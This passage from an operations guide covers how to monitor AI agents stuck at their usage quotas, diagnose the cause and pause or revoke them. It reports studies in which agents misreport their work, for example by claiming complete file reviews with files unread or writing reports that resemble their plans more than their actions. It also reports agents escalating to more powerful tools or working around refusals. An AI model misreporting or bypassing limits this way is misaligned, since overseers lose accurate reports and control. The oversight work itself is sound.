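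Amazon's detector has a similar weakness. AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection* explains that the detector learns a band of expected values from up to two weeks of data and retrains when values change gradually or suddenly. An AWS support page says the band can take up to several hours to adapt to a sudden change and warns of false alarms in the meantime. But if a thief or a loop caused the change, those alarms are correct, and the detector is wrong to stop raising them once the band adapts.

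An operator can tell Amazon's detector to exclude certain periods from training, which keeps a bad week out of the baseline if somebody has recognised it as bad. The operator can also freeze the baseline and change it only when the owner confirms that the new level is legitimate. This takes some effort, because a new model or a new kind of task can make a frozen baseline wrong.

### How a cap keeps alerts from firing

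A cap limits how far use can rise above its baseline. Suppose an alert is set at twice the 95th percentile of an agent's spending per session. If a spending limit cuts off every session at $300, the 95th percentile settles at $300 and the alert threshold becomes $600, which no session can reach. The alert already fails once the 95th percentile passes $150, because the threshold is then above the $300 limit.

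Likewise, an alert set at *n* times normal use can go off only if normal use is below 1/*n* of the cap. For Amazon's multiples of 5, 3 and 2, normal use must be below 20%, 33% and 50% of the cap, respectively. Most agents with a sensibly sized quota use more than half of it, so none of the three alerts could fire on their total use.

Thresholds based on standard deviations don't reliably detect persistent use at a quota. If the code-review agent, with its quota of 10 million tokens a day, normally uses 9 million with a standard deviation of 0.9 million, Amazon's warning level is 10.8 million and its critical level is 11.7 million, both above the quota. If the agent then uses the full 10 million every day for weeks, the daily figure stops varying and the band of expected values narrows to the quota itself, so the first value outside the band will come when the agent returns to normal use.

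### Measures of saturation

Alerts for persistent use work better when they measure use directly against the ceiling, for example as the share of time an agent spends at or above 95% of its limit. If the code-review agent works at an even pace, it spends about 6% of the day there when its work would take 101% of its daily quota, and 81% when its work would take 500%. This measure doesn't use a baseline, so weeks of high use can't make it less sensitive.

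The threshold is 95% instead of 100% because agents often stop slightly short of their quota. If each review takes 580,000 tokens and the agent's software won't start a review that would exceed the quota, the agent stops after 17 reviews with 98.6% of its quota used, even if hundreds more are waiting.

The time an agent spends at its ceiling measures utilisation but not saturation, which is how far demand exceeds the limit. To measure saturation, an operator also needs the number of refused requests per accepted request. If the limit is 20 requests a second, an agent that sends 20.2 a second and one that sends 100 are both constantly at the ceiling, but the first has about 0.01 refusals per accepted request and the second has 4.

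Retries inflate this ratio. The software can correct for this by giving each request an identifier that stays the same across retries, so that the monitor counts each request only once. A high ratio combined with low use suggests that the agent isn't at its own limit, as when Azure refused a customer who was using 0.6% of his allowance.

An agent that waits for quota generates no refusals, so the third useful measure is the length of its queue. Whether the queue is growing or shrinking matters as much as its length. Under a quota of 10 million tokens a day, a single job of 70 million tokens creates a long queue that clears within a week. An agent that receives 11 million tokens of work every day starts with a much shorter queue, but it grows by 1 million tokens a day.

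For processor time, memory and disk access, the operating system can measure waiting directly. The Linux kernel documentation describes a running total of stalled time for each control group, which an operator can read once a day to calculate the share of the day that an agent's processes spent stalled. If the memory total rises by 21,600 seconds between two midnights, at least one of the agent's processes was waiting for memory during a quarter of the day. Linux also reports stall averages, but they cover five minutes at most, which is too short for this purpose.

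In Linux, this is the "some" total. A separate "full" total counts only the time when every process with work to do was stalled at once. A high "some" figure with a low "full" figure means the agent is short of a resource but still making progress. Long periods of "full" stalling mean the agent spends almost all its time waiting.

Zheng and colleagues criticise tools that use these figures to decide when to kill processes, because an agent's memory bursts last only one or two seconds, too short for the tools to react. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to measuring conditions that last for days. A bigger limitation for that purpose is that the figures don't cover model tokens or money. When an agent sleeps after a refused model call, the kernel counts it as idle, not stalled.

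### The cumulative-sum test

Small increases that last a long time call for a test that adds up evidence. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, comes from factory quality control, where engineers use it to notice that a machine has drifted slightly. It keeps a running score:

*S*_t = max(0, *S*_(t−1) + *x*_t − *m* − *k*)

Here *x*_t is the latest measurement, *m* is the normal average, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The score rises when a measurement exceeds *m* + *k*, falls when it doesn't, and never goes below zero. The test raises an alarm when the score passes a limit *h*. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, *k* is usually half the increase the user wants to detect, and a common choice is *k* = ½ and *h* = 5, both in standard deviations.

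Suppose the code-review agent normally uses 6 million tokens a day with a standard deviation of 1 million, so *m* = 6, *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. On day 4 its average use rises to about 7.5 million.

| Day | Tokens used (millions) | Change before the floor at zero | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 7.6 | +1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 7.1 | +0.6 | 1.7 |
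| 6 | 7.9 | +1.4 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 7.4 | +0.9 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 7.8 | +1.3 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 7.0 | +0.5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | +1.2 | 7.0 |

The score passes 5 on day 8, the fifth day of higher use. No single day reaches 8 million, so a warning set at 2 standard deviations would never have gone off. The score also helps date the change, since it was last at zero on day 3. An estimate of the new level is *m* + *k* plus the score divided by the number of days it has been above zero, or 6.5 + 5.3/5 = 7.56 million.

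*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares CUSUM with a plain alarm set at 3 standard deviations. CUSUM detects an increase of one standard deviation after 10.4 measurements on average, while the plain alarm takes 43.9. The plain alarm is faster for an increase of four standard deviations, taking 1.2 measurements on average compared with 2.0 for CUSUM. The textbook therefore recommends running both. When nothing has changed, CUSUM produces a false alarm about once in 465 measurements and the plain alarm about once in 370.

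Those figures are for tests that look for decreases as well as increases. Looking only for increases roughly halves the false alarms, to about one in 930 measurements. An operator who checks 100 agents daily would still get a false alarm about every nine days. The figures also assume that measurements are independent and follow a bell curve. Token use is skewed towards high values, which taking logarithms helps correct. Hourly figures also follow the working day, and using a separate *m* for each hour of the day helps account for this.

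CUSUM works better under a cap than a threshold set at a multiple of normal use, provided *m* stays fixed. In the earlier example, the agent normally uses 9 million of its 10 million tokens, so *k* is 0.45 million and *h* is 4.5 million. Using the full quota adds 0.55 million to the score each day, so the alarm comes on the ninth day. But if the agent was already using its whole quota when the operator measured *m*, then *m* + *k* is above the cap and the score never rises above zero. For such an agent, *x*_t should be something the cap doesn't limit, such as the queue length or the number of different requests refused.

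The score needs resetting after each investigation. An agent that normally uses 6 million tokens but has spent a month at 10 million has a score of about 105. If the score fell by 0.5 each normal day, it would take about 210 days to return to zero, and the test would raise an alarm on most of them. The textbook suggests restarting at half of *h* instead of zero in case the repair didn't work. That cuts the average delay in detecting an increase of one standard deviation from 10.4 measurements to 6.35 and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent.

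### Evidence from tests on agents

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) applied the same running score to individual steps of an agent's work. His monitor learns from healthy runs to predict each step's text, tool use and model uncertainty, then adds up the prediction errors. In live tests on nine collections of agent runs, it caught between 48% and 100% of the loops he deliberately caused.

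The monitor did better the longer a fault lasted. Dubey compared it with a simpler monitor that judged each step on its own. The CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when three or fewer steps followed the start of the fault, and 40 points higher when nine or more did. The two monitors differ in more than the running score, so not all of the gap is due to CUSUM. Still, the pattern is encouraging for operators whose agents have been stuck for days.

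Thresholds didn't carry over between agents. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and used it on another doing the same tasks, it gave false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and separated good runs from bad ones about as well as chance. It worked well after recalibration on the second model. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a CUSUM rule tuned on GPT-4o-mini similarly caught only 6 of 18 deliberately degraded conversations with Llama-3 70B, and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. These conversations were set up to remove the decline that a growing history otherwise causes, leaving only the deliberate change. In a separate set of conversations without that correction, performance declined from the first turn, so there was no healthy period to learn from. An agent that has been in a loop since it was installed poses the same problem.

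An agent's behaviour can also signal a problem before it reaches the ceiling. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) tracked warnings for loops, missing evidence and other problems in multi-agent systems. It found that in failed runs that produced a warning, 47% to 64% of the tokens, depending on the difficulty level, went on work after the first warning. An operator who waits for the quota to run out therefore pays for a good deal of avoidable work. However, these figures leave out successful runs, and coding agents that finish their tasks often repeat commands too.

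### Fixed references

Operators can compare an agent's usage with a budget for each task, which doesn't change with the agent's behaviour. They can set the budget from a trial run rather than asking the agent, since agents are poor at estimating their token use. If a review used 100,000 tokens in the trial, Smékal's multiplier of 1.9 gives a budget of 190,000. An agent that exceeds this budget on most reviews for a week is worth checking, even if it did the same the week before.

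Zheng and colleagues propose letting an agent declare how much memory it needs before it runs a command. They argue that past runs are a poor guide to an agent's behavior, and report that three runs of the same task took 222, 259 and 402 seconds. A monitor could compare each command's actual memory use with the declaration. Declarations are weaker evidence when misuse is possible, because an agent acting on planted instructions could declare a larger amount.

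An agent's use can also be compared with that of other agents on the same task. If 20 agents review code and the median review takes 500,000 tokens, an agent that averages 1.2 million stands out at 2.4 times the median, and it will still stand out next month if the gap persists. Cloudflare's dashboard makes a cruder comparison, counting users whose cost is at least twice the median. It doesn't match users by task, so it will tend to pick out those with the most demanding jobs.

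Peer comparison fails when the same thing affects every agent. A broken tool shared by all 20 agents raises the median along with each agent's use, and a common cap can hold them all at the same level. Comparing their use with a fixed budget would reveal the broken tool. An outdated budget is easier to spot when every agent exceeds it by the same amount.

Comparing agents requires knowing which agent made each request. Cloudflare warns that without an identity attached to requests, its detector groups all usage under one anonymous user. Fifty agents that share a key then have a single baseline, and a tenfold increase in one agent's requests may barely change the total.

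### What to count for permissions

Lu and colleagues go too far when they write that the signal of a rogue account "is never a new tool or a blocked action", only more of what the account may already do. Some of the thieves that Google's researchers describe switched on AI services that the victim had turned off, and others created new accounts. A monitor for permissions should count the agent's first use of each permission it holds, and every action that creates accounts, enables services or changes access rights.

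Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, list these security events as specific to agents: unauthorised tool calls, actions beyond assigned privileges, misuse of delegated credentials, and operations under a wrong or unverified identity. The first two will appear as refusals if the system enforces its permissions. The other two may produce no refusals, because the credential is valid. To find them, an operator has to compare the calls made with a credential against the agent's own log.

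A monitor should count refusals once per operation and task, so that an agent retrying the same operation in a loop doesn't inflate the total. If an agent is refused the same file through a shell, a web service and a colleague's folder, that counts as three refusals. The count should also include requests for more authority that the owner approved, because an agent that asks for something new every day may never be refused.

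The cumulative-sum test also works on these counts, and it detects the steady refusals that the decaying score of Parkinson and colleagues underrates. Suppose an agent normally gets ten refusals a day, and the operator sets *k* to 10 and *h* to 50. If the agent is refused every half-hour, or 48 times a day, the cumulative sum rises by 28 a day (48 − 10 − 10) and passes *h* on the second day.

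## Working out the cause

An alert that an agent is persistently at its limit identifies the agent but not the cause. Lu and colleagues write that Cloudflare's detector "does not decide intent" and that an administrator has to do so. The operator has to find evidence that would differ between legitimate heavy load, malfunction, pressure and misuse. Eight indicators help, though published evidence supports only some of them.

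| Indicator | Legitimate heavy load | Malfunction | Pressure | Misuse | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished work per million tokens | Normal | Near zero | Low | Low on the provider's meter | Measurements of failing agents; reasoning for misuse |
| Repeats of a call or file edit | Some, with new results | Many, with the same result | Many, with small changes | No clear pattern | Measurements of loops; reasoning for the rest |
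| Match with assigned task and schedule | Good | Right task, wrong amount | Good, but the task is too big | Poor | Incident reports and reasoning |
| Type of refusal | Out of quota | The same refusal many times | Out of quota, then out of scope | Out of scope, or none | Reasoning |
| New hosts, tools or resources | Few, and the task explains them | Few, apart from duplicates | Some, after failures | Often | One experiment and incident reports |
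| Requests for more authority | Rare and specific | Rare, or identical | After failures | Unconnected to the task | Experiments on tool choice; reasoning |
| Change of caller or location | None | None | None | Common after theft of a credential | Incident reports and reasoning |
| Demand after the backlog clears | Falls | Stays high | Returns with the next large task | Stays high | Reasoning, with a parallel from server troubleshooting |

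### Finished work and repetition

If each review takes 580,000 tokens, the code-review agent completes about 1.7 reviews per million tokens. That ratio stays the same under legitimate heavy load but falls towards zero if the agent is stuck in a loop. If a thief uses 2 million of the 10 million daily tokens, the ratio is still 1.7 by the token count in the agent's own log, but 1.4 by the count on the provider's meter. A gap between the two ratios points to use outside the agent. An employee's private work goes through the agent, so it lowers both ratios.

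The ratio depends on what counts as finished. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models sets of files to review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single distinctive line of a file counted as reading it. A count of submitted reviews would have included all of these runs as finished. Operators should count something the agent doesn't control, such as defects that a later test confirms.

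Repeated tool calls are more informative when the monitor also compares their results. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call with the same arguments and result as an earlier call in the run. Rerunning a test after a repair doesn't count if the result changes. Across six models, an average of 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one.

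One loop is still weak evidence of a fault. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped in 29% of runs when it had its full history, and in 57.3% when its software summarised older steps to save space. With summaries, about 75% of all runs failed, compared with 85% of looping runs. Agents that run for days often need summaries, and a change in how often the software makes them can by itself increase repetition. When Chen and colleagues deleted the record of an agent's latest call, the chance that it would repeat the call rose from 3.3% to 48.8%.

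*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a simpler check. Its software keeps a fingerprint of each call's tool and arguments and looks for repeats among the last 20 calls, which catches stuck loops within three repetitions. But the fingerprint leaves out the result, so the check could also flag legitimate reruns of a test. If the fingerprint included the result, a timestamp in the output would make repeated calls look new, and an agent correctly waiting for a slow job could still be flagged for getting "still running" many times.

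A reminder can help distinguish a passing loop from a persistent one. *RADAgent* (2026) describes a system for processing DNA-sequencing data that detects repeated calls and tells the model to summarise its work. This stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and in the other two the agent continued until it reached its call limit. For file edits, an operator needs to know the particular model's baseline rate of repetition, since Bai and colleagues found that about half the file actions of the costlier models were repeats.

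Operators can also look for the fault in the agent's code. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects for code paths that can repeat without an effective limit, and confirmed 68 faults in 47 of them. In one, the software kept calling the model as long as the model requested web searches, and added to the history each time. Finding such a path is evidence of a malfunction. Finding none doesn't rule one out, because the scan can't detect an agent that stays within its limits but makes no progress.

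### Tasks, refusals and authority

Legitimate heavy use should start when work arrives and come from an assigned task. An operator can check this by comparing hourly use with the ticket system or the release calendar. METR recognised the theft it suffered in a similar way, when it realised that the extra use belonged to no evaluation. Lu and colleagues say that Cloudflare is building a classifier to sort requests into categories such as coding and writing, which would show whether an account has started a kind of work it has never done before. They add that an employee's side business and the theft of data through a model can look the same from outside.

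Some activity unrelated to an agent's task is normal. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran agents in an isolated environment and recorded every command, file and network host they used. In 18% of the tasks that the agent completed successfully in all three attempts, it also did things unrelated to the task. Unrelated activity is therefore poor evidence of misuse unless it is large or harmful.

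The type of refusal shows which limit the agent has reached. A quota refusal means demand is too high, which any of the four causes can produce, while a scope refusal means the agent tried something outside its grant. The coding software with the call fingerprints already sorts errors into types such as "permission denied" and "rate limit", so operators can often get this information without extra work. If the code-review agent gets 48 refusals for the same file, a fault is likely. Refusals for 48 different files look more like exploration, unless the owner has just given the agent a task that needs those files.

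The order of refusals also helps identify the cause. Quota refusals followed by scope refusals suggest pressure, since agents in ToolPrivBench turned to more powerful tools after narrow ones failed. Requests for more authority are informative too. A request for write access to one repository after a failed attempt to save a repair fits the task, while a request to create accounts doesn't fit a code review. A lack of requests doesn't rule out a stolen credential, which may already grant enough access.

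### New hosts, new callers and the backlog

Contact with an unfamiliar host can be a strong sign of misuse. ROME's developers used the times of its suspicious traffic to trace it to the agent's tool calls. But honest agents also visit new hosts when their usual sources fail. Bühler and colleagues had an agent check a bibliography for invented references in three runs. In one run, after a citation database returned only approximate matches, the agent tried Bing and DuckDuckGo, which it hadn't used in the other two. All three runs passed the tests. An operator should therefore check what happened just before the new contact.

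A change of caller means requests arrive from a new network address or different software, or the agent's log has no record of them. This is good evidence of a stolen credential, although a move to another data centre also changes the address. An employee's private work or planted instructions don't produce this sign, because those requests come from the usual agent.

Demand that outlasts its supposed cause needs another explanation. In a case from Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, an application's response time rose almost tenfold and its processor use nearly quadrupled. The engineers ruled out a brief traffic spike as the cause because its effects should have faded soon after traffic returned to normal, but the problem lasted for days.

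The operator of an agent with a quota first has to work out how long the backlog should last. Suppose the code-review agent receives 6 million tokens of new work a day, plus a single job of 70 million. Its quota of 10 million a day leaves 4 million for the extra job, so it should stay at its ceiling for 17.5 days and then drop to 6 million a day. If it is still using 10 million a day after three weeks, the job no longer explains its usage.

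### Combining the evidence

Even when an indicator fits misuse well, legitimate work can be the more likely cause, because most saturated agents are doing legitimate work. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has published such rates. They assume that legitimate load accounts for 80% of persistently saturated agents, malfunction for 12%, pressure for 6% and misuse for 2%.

To update these shares, the operator multiplies each by the probability of the evidence under that cause, then divides by the total:

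P(cause | evidence) = P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) / Σ P(cause) × P(evidence | cause)

The sum in the denominator covers all four causes.

| Cause | Starting share | Probability of no new output for six hours | Share after this | Probability of contact with an unknown host | Share after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate heavy load | 80% | 0.05 | 26% | 0.02 | 12% |
| Malfunction | 12% | 0.7 | 55% | 0.02 | 25% |
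| Pressure | 6% | 0.4 | 16% | 0.05 | 18% |
| Misuse | 2% | 0.3 | 4% | 0.5 | 45% |

In an example with 10,000 saturated agents, 8,000 have legitimate work, and 400 of those produce nothing for six hours. Another 840 malfunctioning agents, 240 under pressure and 60 that someone is misusing also produce nothing for six hours, which brings the total to 1,540. About 67 of the 1,540 also contact an unknown host, and someone is misusing 30 of those.

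When an agent shows both indicators, misuse is the most likely single cause, but still less likely than the other three combined. Contact with an unknown host would be weaker evidence of misuse without the missing output. It is 25 times as common under misuse as under legitimate load, but legitimate agents are 40 times as numerous, so 51% of the agents that contact an unknown host would be legitimate and 32% misused. Missing output alone is a poor reason to call the security team, since only 60 of the 1,540 agents with missing output are misused.

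The calculation treats the two indicators as independent within each cause, which may be badly wrong. A legitimate agent researching a difficult question may produce no output for hours because it is reading new websites. If 20% of legitimate agents without output contact an unknown host, instead of 2%, the final share for legitimate load rises from 12% to 58%, and the share for misuse falls from 45% to 22%.

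Counting the same fact twice causes a similar error. If an operator checks for output at noon and an hour later and treats the second check as new evidence, the estimated probability of malfunction rises from 55% to 81%, although the second check adds almost no information. Missing output and repeated calls also overlap, because a loop produces both. A safer method is to group related indicators and use only the strongest from each group.

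The starting shares matter just as much. If misuse accounted for 0.5% of saturated agents instead of 2%, with legitimate load making up the difference, the final share for misuse would be 17%. With a starting share of 5%, it would be 67%. Published counts don't supply these starting shares. The 47 faulty projects that Hou and colleagues found are 0.7% of those they scanned, but faults should be more common among agents selected for being at their ceiling.

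An operator's own closed investigations are a better source, but a small number of them leaves plenty of room for error. If 50 investigations found no misuse, the true share could still be nearly 6%, since a 6% rate would produce 50 clean cases about 1 time in 20. The exact percentages therefore matter less than whether reasonable changes to the guesses would change the order of the causes.

### Active tests

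When the records leave several plausible causes, the operator can change something and observe the result. Google advises choosing tests that can distinguish between explanations, considering the risk of each test, and recording every change so that engineers can restore the original settings. The predictions below come from reasoning unless a source is named.

Asking the owner is usually the easiest test. The question should be specific, such as which task used last week's 70 million tokens, who assigned it and when it should end. If the load is legitimate, the owner can name a task and an end date that the operator can check. If the cause is a malfunction, the owner recognises the task but is surprised by the amount. If the cause is pressure, the owner may describe a nightly job that plainly needs more than the quota. If the cause is misuse, the owner often won't recognise the work.

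The owner's answer misleads when the owner is responsible for the misuse or approves it out of habit. It can also mislead when a colleague gave the agent legitimate work without telling the owner. The ticket system provides an independent check in either case.

An operator can test whether the limit was blocking useful work by raising it slightly for a short time. If the operator raises the code-review agent's quota from 10 million to 12 million tokens, an agent under legitimate load should complete about 20 reviews a day instead of 17, or stop below the new limit once it has no more work. A looping agent will use the extra tokens and finish nothing. Under pressure, tasks that just missed the old limit will finish, but a task that needs 50 million tokens still won't. A thief may take the extra tokens while the amount of assigned work completed stays the same, so this test is a bad choice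 if other evidence already points to misuse.

*Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a case where raising a cap worked. With a cap of 10 tool calls, an agent answering questions from linked data ran out of calls on 62 of 148 questions. With a cap of 30, it ran out on only 3 and averaged about 11 rounds of tool calls per question, well below the cap. Higher caps changed little.

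An agent that uses more after its quota is raised didn't necessarily need the increase. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a search agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro different caps on tool calls. It averaged 7.87 searches with a cap of 10, 13.77 with a cap of 30 and 14.24 with a cap of 100. Raising the cap from 10 to 30 increased its searches by 75%, but its accuracy only from 10.3% to 10.5%. Across five models, *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) found no relation between how much of a budget a model used and whether extra budget helped. The operator should therefore judge the test by the work the agent finishes.

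Telling the agent about the larger limit can also distort the result. Liu and colleagues found that agents that saw their remaining budget after each call made better use of larger budgets than agents that didn't. A legitimate agent might therefore expand its work to fill the new allowance. To avoid this, the operator can keep the agent's instructions and budget display unchanged during the test.

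Chance can hide the effect if the test is too short. If the sizes of reviews vary with a standard deviation equal to their mean, the number completed in a day varies by about four, which is more than the expected gain of about three. Over a week, the expected gain is 24 reviews and the chance variation is about 12, so even a week is only just long enough, assuming the operator already knows the normal rate well.

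A smaller quota costs less and gives an intruder less to use. If the operator cuts the quota to 8 million tokens, output from legitimate work should fall by about a fifth and the queue should grow faster. A looping agent's output will hardly change, because it was already close to zero. Under pressure, output can collapse, because a nightly review that needs 9 million tokens will no longer finish. Under misuse, the result depends on who uses the quota first. A thief who starts at midnight can take the same amount as before and leave the agent with less.

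Cutting an agent's quota to test it can create the problem the test is meant to detect. With a smaller quota, a legitimate agent may retry more often or turn to more powerful tools. New refusals after the cut are therefore weak evidence about what the agent was doing before.

Rerunning the task shows whether the behaviour comes from the task and its inputs. The operator should use an isolated copy, because a task that creates servers or sends messages would otherwise do so again. A legitimate task should use a similar amount the second time. A fault in the agent's code should recur, and so should a conflict between the task and its limit. Extra use by someone with a stolen credential should disappear, because it was never part of the task. Planted instructions will take effect again unless the operator removes them, so a second rerun with clean inputs can help identify them.

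Bühler and colleagues provide some evidence that reruns are comparable. They ran each of 77 tasks three times with each of three models and measured how similar the runs were in their commands, files and hosts. Sets of three runs of one task were more similar than sets that included another task in 92.2% of comparisons. For hosts, the measure is

similarity = Σ min(*p*, *q*) / Σ max(*p*, *q*)

where *p* and *q* are the shares of connections that each run made to a given host. If one run makes 10 connections to one host and 2 to another, and the rerun makes 20 and 4, the similarity is 1. If the rerun instead sends half its connections to a new host and splits the rest as before, the similarity falls to 0.33.

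The measure detects new destinations well but can miss a loop, because repeating the same mix of actions ten times leaves its value at 1. An operator also needs to compare the total amounts. Legitimate reruns often differ twofold in the amount they use, so only a much larger gap is informative. A loop may also fail to recur because somebody has since repaired the tool that caused it.

### The agent's own account

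Operators can ask an agent what it has been doing, but its answer is weak evidence. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs that Smyth and colleagues recorded, the agent claimed a complete review or didn't mention that it had skipped files. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The tasks were feasible and the tools worked, so an agent may misreport even when no limit has blocked it.

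Agents' reports on everyday work also leave out most of what the agents did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, and found that the final report referred to about one action in eleven. A short summary has to omit routine steps, so this isn't alarming by itself. The more serious finding is that reports resembled the agent's stated plan more closely as its actions departed from that plan. An agent that meant to review 20 files and got stuck on the third might therefore describe something closer to a review of all 20.

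A second model asked to check the report may accept claims that a human reader would not. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared a model's judgments with a human reader's on 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. The model found that the logs supported 66 of the claims, while the human accepted only 36. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about how often agents' claims are false.

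Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that agents' transcripts have sometimes omitted part of their activity or failed to match their actions. Metering therefore belongs outside the agent, where a gateway or the provider can count tokens and the operating system can record commands, files and connections. The transcript and the outside record can differ greatly even in an honest run. In the bibliography check, the transcript showed one action where Bühler and colleagues recorded 35 connections to the citation database. The agent's machine can't record what a thief does elsewhere with a copied credential, so the operator also needs the provider's figures.

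The outside record has to contain enough detail to reconstruct each action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned. With such a log, an operator can count calls but can't tell whether the agent repeated one query 500 times or copied 500 different customer records.

The operator can still use the agent's explanation to decide what to check. If the agent reports that a testing tool keeps returning an error, the operator can call the tool with the same input and see whether it fails.

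## What to do while the cause is unknown

Tests and reruns can take hours or days, and meanwhile the agent may keep spending money or changing files. The operator therefore has to choose a temporary response before knowing the cause. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026) points out that a competent team can cut off an agent in minutes but needs longer to decide what kind of incident it has, and that often there is no attacker.

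### Seven possible responses

| Response | What it stops | What continues | Cost if the work is legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Nothing | Everything | None |
| Ask the owner | Nothing until the owner answers | Everything | A few minutes of the owner's time |
| Slow down | Part of the spending | All kinds of action, at a lower rate | Late work |
| Read-only or simulated actions | Changes to real systems | Token use and reading | Unfinished work, some of it to redo |
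| Freeze | The agent's own processes | Outside jobs, and anyone else using its credentials | Stopped work, dropped connections |
| Revoke credentials | New access with those credentials | Jobs already started | Stopped work, including other software that shares the credentials |
| Terminate | The agent's own processes, for good | The same as with a freeze | Stopped work and lost context |

Watching is reasonable when the agent's limits already cap the losses it can cause. The code-review agent, for example, can't use more than 10 million tokens a day. But a token quota doesn't limit damage to files and databases, so watching is much less suitable for an agent with broad write access.

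AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends slowing an agent as it approaches its daily budget, so that heavy but normal traffic continues at a lower rate. Slowing an agent that is stuck in a loop also reduces what it costs per hour, but does little to stop a single damaging call, such as one that deletes a table. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) warn in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that rate limits may fail when one request sets off actions across several services.

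If an agent seems to be abusing its tools, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises disabling them or switching to read-only ones, and requiring approval for high-impact actions. A read-only code-review agent, for example, could still draft comments for a person to publish later. But a read-only agent keeps using tokens and may still be able to send what it reads to an outside address. The operator can also simulate actions by placing software between the agent and its tools that records each attempted change and returns a success message without making the change. This lets the operator see what the agent would have done, but any later work that relies on the simulated changes has to be discarded.

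### Why freezing often beats killing

If an agent runs in its own Linux control group, one command freezes every process in the group until someone unfreezes them, and another kills them all. Both halt the agent, but killing the processes also destroys the agent's working state. Zheng and colleagues note that a killed serverless function can run again and a killed batch job loses its progress, while a killed agent loses all the context its model has built up.

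In the earlier example of a growing history, 40 calls used 1.96 million input tokens. Restarting a killed agent might take that many again to reach the same point. A frozen agent can resume by sending its 90,000-token history with the next call, although the provider may charge full price for that call if the cached copy has expired.

The history is also evidence because it shows what the agent read just before its behaviour changed, where an operator would look for planted instructions. Restarting the task may not recreate that history. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, the agent produced three entirely different solutions. AI Investigations (2026), an unofficial playbook, recommends suspending the process, or pausing and copying the virtual machine, so that investigators can save its memory before deciding what to do next.

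Freezing has drawbacks too. A frozen process still occupies memory and may hold a lock on a database that other software needs. Its network connections can time out, so the agent may hit a series of errors when it resumes and start retrying. Freezing also has less advantage over killing the agent if the agent's software saves every step to disk, because a killed agent can then resume from the saved history. If a vendor hosts the agent, the operator may have no process to freeze.

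### What freezing can't stop

Freezing a control group affects only processes on that machine. It would not have stopped the charges for the servers the DN42 agent had already created. Batch requests in a provider's queue will still run, and so will any agents the frozen one has handed work to. The operator has to list everything the agent started and stop each item separately.

Freezing the code-review agent also doesn't stop a thief who has copied its key, and it leaves the thief the whole quota. Revoking the key disables every copy, but the operator should confirm that it took effect. The security vendor Reco warns that refresh tokens (which obtain new credentials) and cached sessions can survive an incomplete revocation. NHIMG adds that a long-lived secret may have spread into logs, caches or later jobs, so resetting one credential may not be enough.

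Only the service that issued a key can cancel it, and the account holder who has to request this may not know that the key has leaked. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays an article, sponsored by the security vendor BeyondTrust, about a leak at the coding-agent company OpenCode. The leak exposed keys that some customers had stored for services such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Customers reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night.

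AI Investigations recommends revoking credentials before freezing the agent, since this leaves the agent's memory intact. That order is right if a thief may have a copy of the credentials, but otherwise it may be better to freeze the agent first. An agent that is still running when its credentials stop working will start getting refusals, and it might then try the blocked operations by other routes, which Errico and colleagues list among the risks of agents. Revocation is also harder to undo than freezing, because someone has to issue a new credential and install it in every program that used the old one.

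### Running or pausing for another hour

The table below adds invented costs to the illustrative probabilities from the previous section. Pausing here means freezing the agent.

| Cause | Cost of running for an hour | Cost of pausing for an hour | Starting share | Share after six hours without new output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate heavy load | $0 | $1,000 | 80% | 26% |
| Malfunction | $2,000 | $0 | 12% | 55% |
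| Pressure | $500 | $300 | 6% | 16% |
| Misuse | $20,000 | $500 | 2% | 4% |

The expected cost of a choice is the sum of its costs under each cause, weighted by the shares. At the starting shares, this gives

running: 0.80 × $0 + 0.12 × $2,000 + 0.06 × $500 + 0.02 × $20,000 = $670

pausing: 0.80 × $1,000 + 0.12 × $0 + 0.06 × $300 + 0.02 × $500 = $828

so the operator should let the agent run. After six hours without new output, running costs about $1,950 and pausing about $330 (using unrounded shares), so the operator should pause it.

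Pausing the agent now costs less because nearly all of that cost comes from interrupting legitimate work, which is now much less likely. Letting it run costs more, mainly because a malfunction is now the most likely cause and adds about $1,090 to the cost, up from $240. Misuse adds about $780, even though it has only a 4% chance of being the cause.

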